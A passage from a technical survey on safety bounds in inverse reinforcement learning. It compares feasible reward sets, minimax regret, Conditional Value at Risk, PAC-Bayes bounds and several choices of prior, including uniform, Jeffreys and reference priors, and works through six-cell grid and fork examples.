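One improvement is to let the adversary choose only among reward functions that fit the demonstrations, known as the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the idea to Ng and Russell (2000) and credits Metelli and co-authors (2021) with the first explicit definition. For an optimal demonstrator, the set contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible return. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the set to imperfect demonstrators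 by allowing a shortfall in return between two known limits.

If a flawless demonstrator takes the detour in the six-cell grid, the set contains every red weight below −0.171. If the demonstrator may fall short by up to 0.1, the set contains every red weight below −0.06. In both cases, bounding the short route's loss also requires a lower limit on the weight. The worst loss is 1.65 with a limit of −2 and 0.75 with a limit of −1. Under a uniform prior with the same limits, the 0.95 Value at Risk was 1.56 and 0.71. Giving up the prior's density changes the bound little here, whereas raising the limit from −2 to −1 cuts it by more than half. Some limit is unavoidable, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that it is unclear what bias a particular one introduces.

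Computing the worst loss is fairly easy in the environment where the demonstrator acted. An optimal demonstrator's return is the best possible under every reward function in the set, so the loss is the demonstrator's return minus that of the policy being evaluated. This difference is linear in the rewards, so a linear program can maximise it. In a new environment, the best policy changes with the reward function. Finding the worst loss then means maximising a convex function, which Lazzati and Metelli describe as computationally hard in general.

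Estimating the set can also take a great deal of data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

for S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, and that uniform sampling comes close to this minimum. In a large task, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the requirement.

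Lazzati and colleagues show that assuming a linear reward does not remove the dependence on the number of states. Their proof uses a single decision with two actions, where the first earns an unknown amount between −1 and 1 and the second earns nothing. If the demonstrator picks the first action in every state, any amount from 0 to 1 fits, but if the demonstrator picks the second action in just one state, only 0 fits. An observer who has skipped a single state cannot tell which set is correct, and so has to check every state.

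This also shows that a strict definition of fit can be fragile, since one slip among 10,000 states changes the whole set. Lazzati and colleagues propose measuring the degree of fit instead, by how far the return of the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best possible return under a given reward function. If someone chooses a muffin over cake, a reward function that values muffins at 0.99 and cake at 1 is nearly compatible, while one that values muffins at 0 is not. Under this measure, one slip among 10,000 equally likely states adds at most 0.0001 to the shortfall. Their algorithm decides whether a given reward function is compatible enough, and in linear tasks the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The user must still choose the cut-off, which is a judgement about the demonstrator, much like the choice of c.

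*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. Someone declares a maximum shortfall for each one, and the method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every declaration. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues also prove a condition under which it must shrink. For example, if earlier demonstrators have tried 100 state-action pairs and a new one spends 20% of the time on other pairs, the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is below 0.2/100 = 0.002, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1.

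Demonstrators need not be good individually if together they cover enough of the task. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best return with one demonstrator and 0.043 short with 20. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy method barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted the pooled behaviour, which mostly ignored the portals. This is good evidence against relying on one particular likelihood, though Kim and colleagues did not test a Bayesian method or calculate a safety bound.

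Their set still contains useless reward functions, such as one that gives the same reward everywhere, so they pick the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy. The useless functions do no harm to an upper bound on policy loss, because every policy has zero loss under a constant reward. Falsely declaring a demonstrator flawless is more serious. Suppose the red cell is harmless, but a demonstrator who has been declared flawless takes the detour out of habit. The set then leaves out the true reward function, and the bound on the detour's loss is 0 when the true loss is 0.154. A softmax posterior would still have given some probability to the red cell being harmless.

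### Minimax regret

The feasible set can also guide the choice of policy. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest loss, or regret, over the set is smallest. Regan and Boutilier applied this rule in 2009 to Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards, and used it to decide which questions about the rewards to ask a user. Minimax regret is usually less conservative than maximising the worst possible return, because a low return adds no regret if no other policy could have done better.

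Suppose the red weight could be anything from −2 to 0 and there are no demonstrations yet. The short route's largest regret is 1.65, at a weight of −2, and the detour's is 0.154, at a weight of 0. If the robot takes the short route at random in about one run out of twelve, its largest regret, averaged over runs, falls to 0.14. But if red is a hazard, the robot still loses 1.65 every time it crosses, so a hospital might reasonably refuse to let it randomise.

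Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that existing worst-case methods work only in small or discrete tasks and can be too pessimistic. Ignoring probabilities is a drawback when some reward functions in the set are barely credible.

### Averaging the tail

A compromise is to keep the posterior but pay more attention to its worst part. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose a policy π to maximise

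λ × (average performance of π) + (1 − λ) × (Conditional Value at Risk of π).

The method maximizes average performance over the whole posterior at λ = 1, and over only the worst few per cent of it at λ = 0. Finding the best policy for Value at Risk is NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists. With Conditional Value at Risk, the problem becomes a linear program that a laptop can solve for thousands of states. Javed and colleagues extend the method to continuous tasks with unknown transition probabilities. At each training step, they score the same runs under every sampled reward function, then give extra weight to improving performance under those where the policy does worst.

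One experiment by Brown and colleagues had no demonstrations. A factory must decide whether to replace machine parts at each of four stages of ageing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while neglect is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. The policy never replaces parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaces them at the last stage and sometimes at the two stages before. All this caution comes from the long tail of the gamma distribution that Brown and colleagues chose as the prior for the cost of neglect. A prior with the same average cost and a thinner tail would have given less reason to replace parts.

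In a second experiment, the method had better average and worst-case performance than a fully adversarial algorithm and a maximum-entropy one. Brown and colleagues measured both kinds of performance under the same posterior that the method had used for optimisation, so the comparison does not test what happens when the prior is wrong. They state that the method does not guarantee safety.

Conditional Value at Risk at the 0.95 level can equivalently be defined as the largest average loss obtainable by multiplying each reward function's posterior probability by a factor between 0 and 20, while keeping the total probability at one. This definition shows exactly how the measure depends on the prior. For the observer who gave the hazard a prior weight of 1%, the hazard's posterior probability of 2% can rise to about 40%, which gives the same 0.84 as before. If that observer had given the hazard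 0.1% and moved the other 0.9% to nuisance, the Conditional Value at Risk would be 0.35. With a prior weight of zero, it would be 0.30, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero.

### A range of bounds from a set of priors

In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst specifies a set of priors, calculates the answer under each and reports the range. The range includes the worst answer an adversary could produce by choosing a prior from the set. James Berger reviewed the field in 1994, and Brown and colleagues cite his review for cases without a good prior.

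A common approach is to keep most of the weight on a favoured prior and let a small share go anywhere. Suppose the observer who was nearly sure of the flooring admits a 5% chance that this prior is worthless. The adversary can then move 5% of the prior weight to the hazard, which raises the hazard's posterior probability to 11.5%. The 0.95 Value at Risk now ranges from 0.30 to 1.65, depending on where the 5% goes, and any doubt above about 1.5% is enough to reach 1.65. Hospital staff may find this 1.5% threshold more useful than either bound, because if they are not more than 98.5% sure of the prior, they should not rely on 0.30.

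Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, separate what the data can determine from what the data cannot. They use a single prior for the first part and allow every possible prior for the second. Under some technical conditions, the resulting range of posterior means converges to the range of values that the data cannot rule out as the amount of data grows.

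In inverse reinforcement learning, the data do not determine which of the compatible reward functions is correct. Suppose the red weight is at least −2 and a flawless demonstrator takes the detour. Across all priors over the weights consistent with that choice, the short route's Value at Risk ranges from 0, for a prior concentrated just below −0.171, to 1.65, for one concentrated at −2. The upper end is the worst case over the feasible set. A smaller set of priors would give a tighter range, but excluding the others would require justification.

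### Widening the posterior on purpose

Bayes' rule can produce false confidence when two sources of information conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She has asked for the shortest flight, which suggests reward weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, so at least one source must be misleading.

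Suppose the assistant represents each source by a narrow bell curve of the same width and multiplies the two. The product is an even narrower curve centred on −5 and −5, a pair of weights that neither source supports. Four flights are available: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Under the combined weights the $2 flight is best, so its estimated loss is close to 0. But its loss is 29 if Alice meant what she said, and 5 if her past bookings are the better guide.

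Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to retreat to a broader distribution that includes both original sets of weights, combinations that take some weights from each, and the trade-offs in between. Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for reward functions compatible with behaviour that falls between what the two sources recommend. If the distribution gave Alice's stated preference more than 5% probability, the Value at Risk bound would be at least 29, and the assistant would have good reason to ask her before booking.

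The same approach could help when a designer's prior conflicts with the demonstrations, but it relies on that conflict to reveal the problem. If both favour the same wrong behaviour, most of the combined distribution will too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this as a trade-off, because a distribution broad enough to cover every shared mistake would give the robot little guidance.

### The most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

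Bengio and co-authors (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior only to decide which hypotheses are still plausible, then judge an action by the plausible hypothesis that predicts the most harm. Their hypotheses are theories of how the world produces observations and harm. In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function together with a model of the demonstrator can play the same role.

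Their guarantee holds because, under Bayes' rule, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior probability. If the truth had a prior probability of at least 1% and δ is 0.05, the analyst can therefore keep every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 0.05%. The observer who gave the hazard a prior probability of 1% would keep that hypothesis, since its posterior probability is 2%, and the bound would be 1.65 instead of 0.30.

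The prior does not have to be accurate, but it must give the true hypothesis some probability, and the analyst must know a lower limit on that probability. If the limit is very small, the method keeps nearly every hypothesis and effectively gives a worst-case bound. A continuous prior fails the requirement as it stands because it gives each reward function a probability of zero. The analyst would first have to divide the reward functions into countably many groups.

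### PAC-Bayes bounds when nobody observes the reward

PAC-Bayes theory offers guarantees that hold for any prior, provided that the analyst fixes it before seeing the data. Let P be a prior over policies and Q any other distribution over them, including one chosen after seeing the data. For errors between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

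true error of Q ≤ observed error of Q + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q, P) measures how far Q is from the prior P. A bad prior makes this term large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds, as a safety guarantee must.

Bounding policy loss with this theorem requires observed examples of policy loss, but in inverse reinforcement learning nobody observes the reward. The theorem can still bound errors that are visible in the demonstrations, such as how often the robot's action differs from the demonstrator's. Suppose Q makes no mistakes on 500 independently sampled states, KL(Q, P) is 5 and δ is 0.05. A sharper version of the theorem for the case of no mistakes limits the true rate of disagreement to (5 + 6.8)/500, or about 2.4%.

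A bound on the disagreement rate gives a much looser bound on loss. If rewards differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a wrong action can lose up to 9 in later reward, and a run has the equivalent of ten steps. A policy that disagrees with the demonstrator 2.4% of the time could therefore lose up to about 2.1 compared with the demonstrator. This is far better than the Hoeffding-style bound of 101.9 from one demonstration, though it uses much more data and, like that bound, limits policy loss only if the demonstrator is optimal. It also does not apply to a new environment, where copying the demonstrator's actions may be wrong.

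A more direct method, based on the fact behind Bengio and co-authors' guarantee, keeps every reward function whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. If the likelihood is correct, this set contains the true reward function with probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations. This holds for any prior that is fixed in advance and does not rule out the true reward function, and it requires no observed reward. The largest policy loss over the set is then a valid bound.

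In the six-cell grid, with δ = 0.05 and c = 5, one move "up" leaves all three candidates in the set for every observer considered so far, so they all get a bound of 1.65. If the demonstrator had moved "right", they would all have dropped the hazard and got a bound of 0.30. The prior affects only how quickly the set shrinks. If the demonstrator chose "up" at the start of every run, the observer with equal prior weights would rule out the nuisance after 20 runs, and the observer who gave the hazard a prior weight of 1% would need 38.

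This bound still depends on the accuracy of the demonstrator model, and finding the largest loss over a continuous set can be hard. It also needs a limit on the range of rewards, because no number of runs can distinguish reward functions that predict the same behaviour.

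## Whether a uniform prior is free of assumptions

A uniform prior is meant to leave the choice among reward functions to the demonstrations, but it still depends on a choice by the researcher. A density can only be constant with respect to some quantity, and researchers have picked different quantities, which gives different uniform priors. Ramachandran and Amir spread the probability evenly over a box in which every state has its own reward. Brown and Niekum spread it evenly over feature weights whose absolute values sum to one, and the prior behind the 2020 Atari bounds is uniform over half of a sphere.

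Laplace recommended constant priors in 1812. According to Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, the main criticism of his approach was that a constant prior stops being constant when the unknown is expressed differently. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) gives the simple example of a prior that is uniform in S but not in S². If S lies between 0 and 1, the probability that S is below one half is 50% under a flat prior on S and 25% under a flat prior on S².

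The six-cell grid shows how this affects a safety bound. Suppose again that a flawless demonstrator takes the detour and that the red weight is no lower than −2. The demonstration rules out any penalty smaller than 0.171. One observer might be indifferent about the size of the penalty, another about its order of magnitude, and a third about how many red cells would cancel out the goal's value.

| Quantity with a flat prior | 0.95 Value at Risk of the short route |
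|---|---|
| Size of the red penalty | 1.56 |
| Logarithm of the penalty | 1.44 |
| Red cells needed to cancel the goal (1 divided by the penalty) | 1.02 |

If the true weight is −1.5, the loss is 1.20, so the first two bounds hold and the third fails. The three observers have the same range, the same demonstration and the same knowledge of flooring. The same problem arises in ecology. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015), which deals with kit fox survival and amphibian decline, objects that the same data and model can lead to different conclusions under different parametrisations.

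### Two weights on a line, a circle and a square

A designer who chooses a uniform prior over feature weights must still fix the weights' scale, and there are several ways to do so. Consider two positive weights, and let s be the first weight divided by their sum. Suppose a robot collects everything the second feature offers but misses the first feature, which it should have collected once. If the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the robot's policy loss is s. The 0.95 Value at Risk before any demonstrations is therefore the 95% quantile of s, which depends on which set of scaled weights the prior is uniform over.

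- **Fixed sum.** The weights lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and s is the position along it. A uniform prior on the line makes s uniform between 0 and 1, so the quantile is 0.950.
- **Quarter circle.** Here the squares of the weights sum to one, and the angle θ between the weight vector and the second axis is uniform from 0 to 90 degrees. The share is tan θ / (1 + tan θ), which rises with θ, so its quantile is at 85.5 degrees. The tangent of that angle is 12.71, and 12.71/13.71 = 0.927.
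- **Square.** Each weight is independently uniform between 0 and 1. The first weight is more than t times the second inside a triangle with base 1 and height 1/t, which has area 1/(2t). The area is 0.05 when t is 10, so the quantile is 10/11 = 0.909.

These differences are small. A hospital that could accept a loss of 0.909 could probably accept 0.950.

The units of the features can matter more. If a designer records the first feature, a distance, in units ten times as large, its values and the effect of a given weight both shrink to a tenth. Under the fixed-sum prior, the 95% quantile of that feature's share of the total effect then falls from 0.95 to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.05) = 0.66. Brown and Niekum avoid this in their grid worlds, where every feature is either 0 or 1, but features such as speed or distance have no such natural scale.

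### How extra features shrink a hazard

With k weights whose absolute values sum to one, consider the region where one particular weight has a share greater than s. It is a scaled-down copy of the whole surface, smaller by a factor of 1 − s in each of its k − 1 dimensions, so its probability is (1 − s) to the power k − 1. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% quantile of the share:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/(k − 1))

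The table compares this with the sphere and the cube, which are the many-dimensional versions of the circle and the square. (Those two columns come from numerical integration when there are more than two features.)

| Features | Fixed absolute sum | Sphere | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.927 | 0.909 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.030 |

Brown and Niekum's grid worlds have 8 features, and the Atari method has 64. Increasing the number of features from 2 to 64 divides the quantile by about 21 with the fixed sum, 24 with the sphere and 30 with the cube.

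The same thing happens after a demonstration. Suppose the observer of the six-cell grid knows that red is never good and the goal is never bad, puts a uniform prior on the surface where the absolute weights sum to one, and sees a flawless demonstrator take the detour. If red and the goal are the only features, the short route's 0.95 Value at Risk is 0.86. Now the designer adds six features that occur nowhere in the grid, perhaps because the software was written for a larger building. The bound falls to 0.31, and with 62 such features it falls to 0.04. (In each case it is the figure in the fixed-sum column times 0.9, the short route's feature count for red.)

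Adding irrelevant features lowers the bound but not the true loss. If the true weights are −2 for red and 1 for the goal, the normalised loss is 0.55 however many irrelevant features there are, because their true weights are zero. The bound holds with two features but fails with eight, even though no demonstration has provided evidence that red is any safer.

A uniform prior over many weights makes a single dominant hazard very improbable. The probability that one of k features has more than half of the total weight is k/2^(k − 1), which is about 6% for 8 features and 7 in a billion billion for 64. Yet people often care about one thing far more than everything else combined. For example, a hospital's staff would presumably rather jolt no patients than get every other detail right.

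Trinh and colleagues remove part of the problem by dividing policy loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so any weight on features that never occur cancels out. That weight can still affect the inference when c is finite, because it shrinks the weights on the real features and makes the demonstrator look less reliable. The division also doesn't help with features that occur everywhere but matter to nobody, such as the pattern on the floor tiles. The prior gives weight to those too, which leaves less of the total for the hazard.

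Statisticians have met this difficulty in sparse tables of counts. Berger and colleagues consider 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. A uniform prior over the 1,000 proportions, which is the same as the fixed-sum prior, has the effect of adding one imaginary observation to every category. The two categories that contain all the data then get a combined posterior probability of 5/1,003, or about 0.5%. Berger and colleagues fix this by adding only 1/1,000 of an observation to each category, which raises the combined probability to 75%.

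Under the corresponding prior on reward weights, a few weights probably hold most of the total, as they do under the Dirichlet prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf when its parameter is small. With 64 features, the probability that some feature has more than half of the weight is 71%. This is a much more plausible assumption, but it hardly changes the bound for a robot that mishandles one particular feature. The 95% quantile of that feature's share is 0.038, even lower than under the uniform prior.

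No prior that treats the features alike can do much better. If k features have interchangeable shares that sum to one, each share averages 1/k, and a positive quantity can exceed 20 times its average with a probability of at most 5%. For 64 features, the 95th percentile of a feature's share can therefore be no higher than 20/64, or about 0.31. The limit on how much weight the prior can give a particular hazard comes from treating the features alike, which looks like the uniform prior's most harmless assumption.

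A flat prior in many dimensions can also push an estimate the other way. In another example from Berger and colleagues, an analyst measures each of m unknown amounts once, with an error variance of 1, and puts a flat prior on every amount. The posterior for any single amount is sensible, but as m grows, the posterior for the average of their squares concentrates tightly around a value that is 2 too high. With 10,000 amounts that are all really zero, the posterior for that average would have a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.024. Policy loss is also a single number calculated from many unknown weights, so a prior that works well for each weight may still give a poor estimate of the loss.

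### Flat over rewards, uneven over behaviour

A prior can be uniform over a parameter and still be very informative about the outcomes that depend on it. An observer who considers every red weight from −2 to 0 equally likely is already 91% sure that a flawless demonstrator will take the detour, because 91% of that range lies below −0.171. Somebody with no opinion about the route would presumably say 50%. *Functional Uniform Priors for Nonlinear Modelling* (2011) describes the same effect in curve fitting, where a uniform prior on one parameter between 0 and 5 puts most of its probability on curves that drop quickly towards zero.

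In a task with several outcomes, the prior on behaviour depends on how the designer counts those outcomes. Suppose a corridor forks into two equally long branches. The left branch leads to one final state, and the right branch leads to a room where the agent can choose between two. Only the final states have unknown rewards, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. If the designer had described the room as a single final state, the probability would be 1/2, and if the designer had divided it into nine floor tiles, each a final state, it would be 9/10.

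*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result of this kind. It considers forks where the right side contains a copy of the left side plus something extra. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes going right strictly better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as going left, and this doesn't require a uniform distribution or independent rewards.

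In their Pac-Man example, a ghost on the left would end the game, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For an agent that maximises its average reward over time, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. The discount factor also matters. When it is zero, only the next state's reward counts, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, the agent is as likely to prefer left as right.

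Turner and colleagues point out that "most" here means counting every arrangement of the rewards equally, and that designers do not pick reward functions that way, since they usually try to specify a good one. The same caution applies to a prior over a demonstrator's rewards. A uniform prior implies that demonstrators will probably keep their options open. Under that prior, a nurse is unlikely to stop a procedure early, because stopping gives up every later option.

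The number of outcomes also affects the bound. Suppose the rewards at the fork are uniform between 0 and 1, a flawless demonstrator goes left, and the robot goes right and stops at a fixed spot. Without discounting, the 0.95 Value at Risk of the robot's loss is 0.78 with the room on the right modelled as one state, 0.81 as two and 0.88 as nine. It rises because the left reward is likely to be higher if it beats nine alternatives than if it beats one. Dividing the room into more states therefore loosens the bound here, whereas adding features tightened it in the grid.

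Lazzati and Metelli prove that the imbalance can arise whether the demonstrator acts optimally or follows a softmax policy. In Choi and Kim's five-state chain, for example, the uniform prior gave only a 13% probability that moving right is best in every state. Lazzati and Metelli's alternative prior gives equal weight to every deterministic policy. The fork has four such policies, because a policy must specify a choice in the room on the right even if it never goes there. Two of the four go left, so the probability of going left is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

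But this prior depends on the number of actions available. If the room on the right had a second door, there would be three actions at the fork and the probability of going left would drop to 1/3 again. The prior also changes with the environment and the assumed model of the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli note that the equal weighting may be lost in a new environment. This is a drawback for a method meant to carry behaviour from one environment to another.

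### Jeffreys priors and large stakes

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that gives the same answer in every parametrisation. It sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected data would distinguish one value of the unknown from its neighbours. (With several unknowns, the information is a matrix, and the rule uses its determinant.) If an analyst switches from a quantity to its logarithm, the prior density changes by the factor needed to keep the probabilities the same. The rule also removes the problem of units. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, lists invariance to the scale of the predictors as one of the rule's advantages.

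For a single softmax choice between two actions, the rule gives a simple formula in terms of Δ, the Q-value of the first action minus that of the second.

1. The demonstrator picks the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−cΔ)).
2. The Fisher information about Δ is c²p(1 − p). It is greatest at Δ = 0, where the choice is a coin toss and a small change in Δ has the most effect on it.
3. The square root is c√(p(1 − p)), which equals c / (2 cosh(cΔ/2)).

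The Jeffreys density is therefore proportional to 1/cosh(cΔ/2). For large gaps, it shrinks like exp(−cΔ/2), so large gaps are exponentially unlikely under this prior. In the grid, whenever the detour is better, the gap between "up" and "right" is the loss from taking the short route. This loss is 1.65 if red is a hazard. With c at 5, the prior gives a probability of 95% to a gap below 1.02 and only 1% to a gap above 1.65. After one move "up", the 0.95 Value at Risk is 1.29, which would be too low if red is a hazard.

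With c at 100, the value that Brown and Niekum used for perfect demonstrations, the bound after the same move is 0.065. The floor is the same and the observer has only assumed a more reliable demonstrator, but the prior shrinks the plausible stakes by a factor of 20. The rule has this effect because once a gap is large enough for the demonstrator to choose correctly nearly every time, the choice can no longer distinguish it from a larger gap. The information is then close to zero, so the prior gives almost no weight to such gaps, which are the ones a safety bound is mostly about.

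A flat prior on the demonstrator's probability of going up gives an even lower figure. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) notes that a flat prior on a probability p becomes a logistic density on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the softmax model, the log-odds are cΔ. When c is 5, an observer with this prior is therefore 95% sure, before seeing any data, that the gap Δ is below 0.59. The tail of this prior falls off twice as fast as that of the Jeffreys prior.

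Chen shows in *Objective Bayesian Variable Selection for Binomial Regression Models with Jeffreys's Prior* that, in regression models of this type, the Jeffreys prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution and lighter tails than a t distribution. For the single choice above, the tail has the same exponential form as that of a Laplacian prior with a scale of 2/c. So a prior meant to contain no information has tails close to those of a prior in the informative family.

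The Jeffreys prior does have an advantage when the range is unknown. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which Bayesian REX also uses for preferences, to 262 basketball games from the 2014–15 season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so the maximum likelihood estimate of their strength was minus infinity, which the software printed as −19.24 with a standard error of 845. A recording that loses every comparison would cause the same problem in reward learning. With the Jeffreys prior, all the estimates were finite.

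The prior achieves this by pulling estimates towards equal probabilities, which in a reward model means towards similar rewards for all options. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the prior's density is highest where all the coefficients are zero. They also point out that, for any design, some true coefficients are so large that the usual confidence intervals miss them, whatever the nominal level, and in a safety problem these are the cases with the most at stake.

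A more basic problem is that Jeffreys' rule can break down when the demonstrations don't identify the whole reward function. If some change to the reward has no effect on the demonstrator's behaviour, the Fisher information in that direction is zero, so the determinant is zero everywhere and the rule gives no prior. Kosmidis and Firth can remove the one unidentified quantity in their basketball model by setting the strength of one team, San Antonio, to zero, because only differences between teams matter. Someone bounding a robot's loss in a new building cannot simply set the unidentified part of the reward to zero, because it may affect which policy is best there.

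### A reference prior for every policy

A reference prior, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, is the prior on which the data are expected to have the greatest effect. It is unique and doesn't depend on the parametrisation when there is one unknown, but with several unknowns it depends on which quantity the analyst wants to learn about. Berger and colleagues consider this dependence necessary for good results, and they know of no problem with several unknowns in which they would recommend the Jeffreys rule instead.

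For Brown and Niekum's bound, the quantity of interest is the loss of the policy under evaluation, which is a different function of the weights for each policy. Comparing the three drivers on the simulated highway could therefore require three priors and three posteriors from one demonstration. The analyst must also rank the remaining unknowns by importance, and the answer can depend on the ranking. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* accepts that this ranking requires some prior information or a subjective choice, and defends reference priors as a shared default, provided nobody treats them as a description of ignorance.

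Berger and colleagues look for a single prior that works reasonably well for many quantities. The prior weight of 1/1,000 of an observation in the sparse table came from that search. But a prior can be a good compromise over all the features and still give a low bound for one of them, as happened with the 64 features.

### Declaring the range and the norm

Defenders of the uniform prior can accept all this and reply that it need not represent ignorance. Every prior is uniform in some quantity, and the designer can state the quantity, the range and the norm (the rule that fixes the scale of the weights) and defend them publicly. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* takes this view. It prefers uniform priors and recommends writing parameters in simple forms for which uniformity is a reasonable choice. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) quotes the statisticians Bernardo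 and Smith as saying, in effect, that no "objective" prior represents ignorance, and treats such priors as a tool for limiting the effect of the choice of prior.

The reply works well for the range. A red weight of −2, with the goal worth 1, means that crossing one red cell is as bad as losing the goal twice. Hospital staff can say whether any floor could be worse than that. They need to be asked because the bound depends heavily on the range. Changing the lower limit from −2 to −20 raises the short route's 0.95 Value at Risk from 1.56 to 17. Berger and colleagues warn that very wide ranges are more dangerous than no range at all. Without a limit, the calculation usually fails visibly, whereas a wide limit produces an ordinary-looking answer that mostly reflects the limit.

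It works less well for the norm. A nurse cannot say whether a colleague's feature weights lie on a sphere or on the surface where absolute values sum to one. Brown and Niekum justify their norm by the need for some fixed scale and by its use in earlier papers, but neither is a reason to believe that the weights are uniform on it. The choice of norm has a limited effect. In the earlier table, switching from the fixed sum to the cube lowers the quantile by 4% with two features and by about a third with eight or 64. A designer could calculate the bound under all three norms and report the largest.

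The weak point is the number of features, which is still open after a range and a norm are declared. In the Atari method, the 64 features are the outputs of a neural network, and their number is an engineering decision made without the demonstrator's values in mind. A designer keen to deploy a robot can therefore keep the prior uniform, list more features and get much the same result as with an optimistic prior.

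A designer could group the features first, for example by putting a uniform prior on how the total weight divides between red flooring and everything else. The 95% quantile of red's share is then 0.95 however many other features there are. But a single prior cannot give three hazards uniform shares, because each share would have a mean of 0.5 and the means would sum to 1.5, while the shares can sum to at most 1. The designer has to use a separate prior for each hazard, as with reference priors, or decide which hazards deserve more weight, which makes the prior informative. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* suggests that an expert's openly subjective prior may be preferable anyway, because other people can then see the judgement and argue with it.

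## Whether demonstrations outweigh the prior

In many statistical problems, the choice of prior matters little once there is enough data. Suppose two analysts estimate how often a demonstrator takes a detour. One starts with a uniform prior on the frequency. The other starts with a prior that has a mean of 5% and counts for as much as 20 earlier runs. After ten runs with eight detours, their estimates are 75% and 30%. After 1,000 runs with 800 detours, they are 79.9% and 78.5%.

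The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width that doesn't depend on the prior. Each observation adds a term to the logarithm of the likelihood, while the prior contributes a single term that never grows. The theorem requires that one of the candidate models produced the data, that the number of unknowns is finite, and that the prior gives positive density to the values around the truth. Different values of the unknowns must also predict different data.

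The frequency of detours meets the last condition, but a reward function often does not. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂, Bayes' rule gives

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If two reward functions make the demonstrations equally likely, their likelihood ratio is 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds regardless of the number of demonstrations.

### One red cell against three white ones

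An example without discounting shows the effect on a safety bound. Red and white cells carry penalties of s and 1 − s, which sum to one, as in Brown and Niekum's normalisation. A flawless demonstrator crosses three white cells to avoid one red cell. The detour must have the smaller total penalty, so 3(1 − s) < s, which means s > 0.75. A robot that crosses the red cell instead has a policy loss of s − 3(1 − s) = 4s − 3, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

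Three analysts see this demonstration. The first has a uniform prior on s, the second has the density 2(1 − s), which favours a small penalty for the red cell, and the third has a Beta(½, ½) prior, the two-peaked shape that Ramachandran and Amir suggested for planning tasks. The first analyst's posterior is uniform between 0.75 and 1. Its 95% quantile is 0.9875, so the bound is 4 × 0.9875 − 3 = 0.95. The table gives the 0.95 Value at Risk for all three analysts.

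| Demonstrations so far | Possible s | Uniform | 2(1 − s) | Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Walks three white cells to avoid red | 0.75 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| The same, 1,000 times | 0.75 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| Also crosses red to avoid nine white cells | 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Also walks five white cells to avoid red | 0.83 to 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

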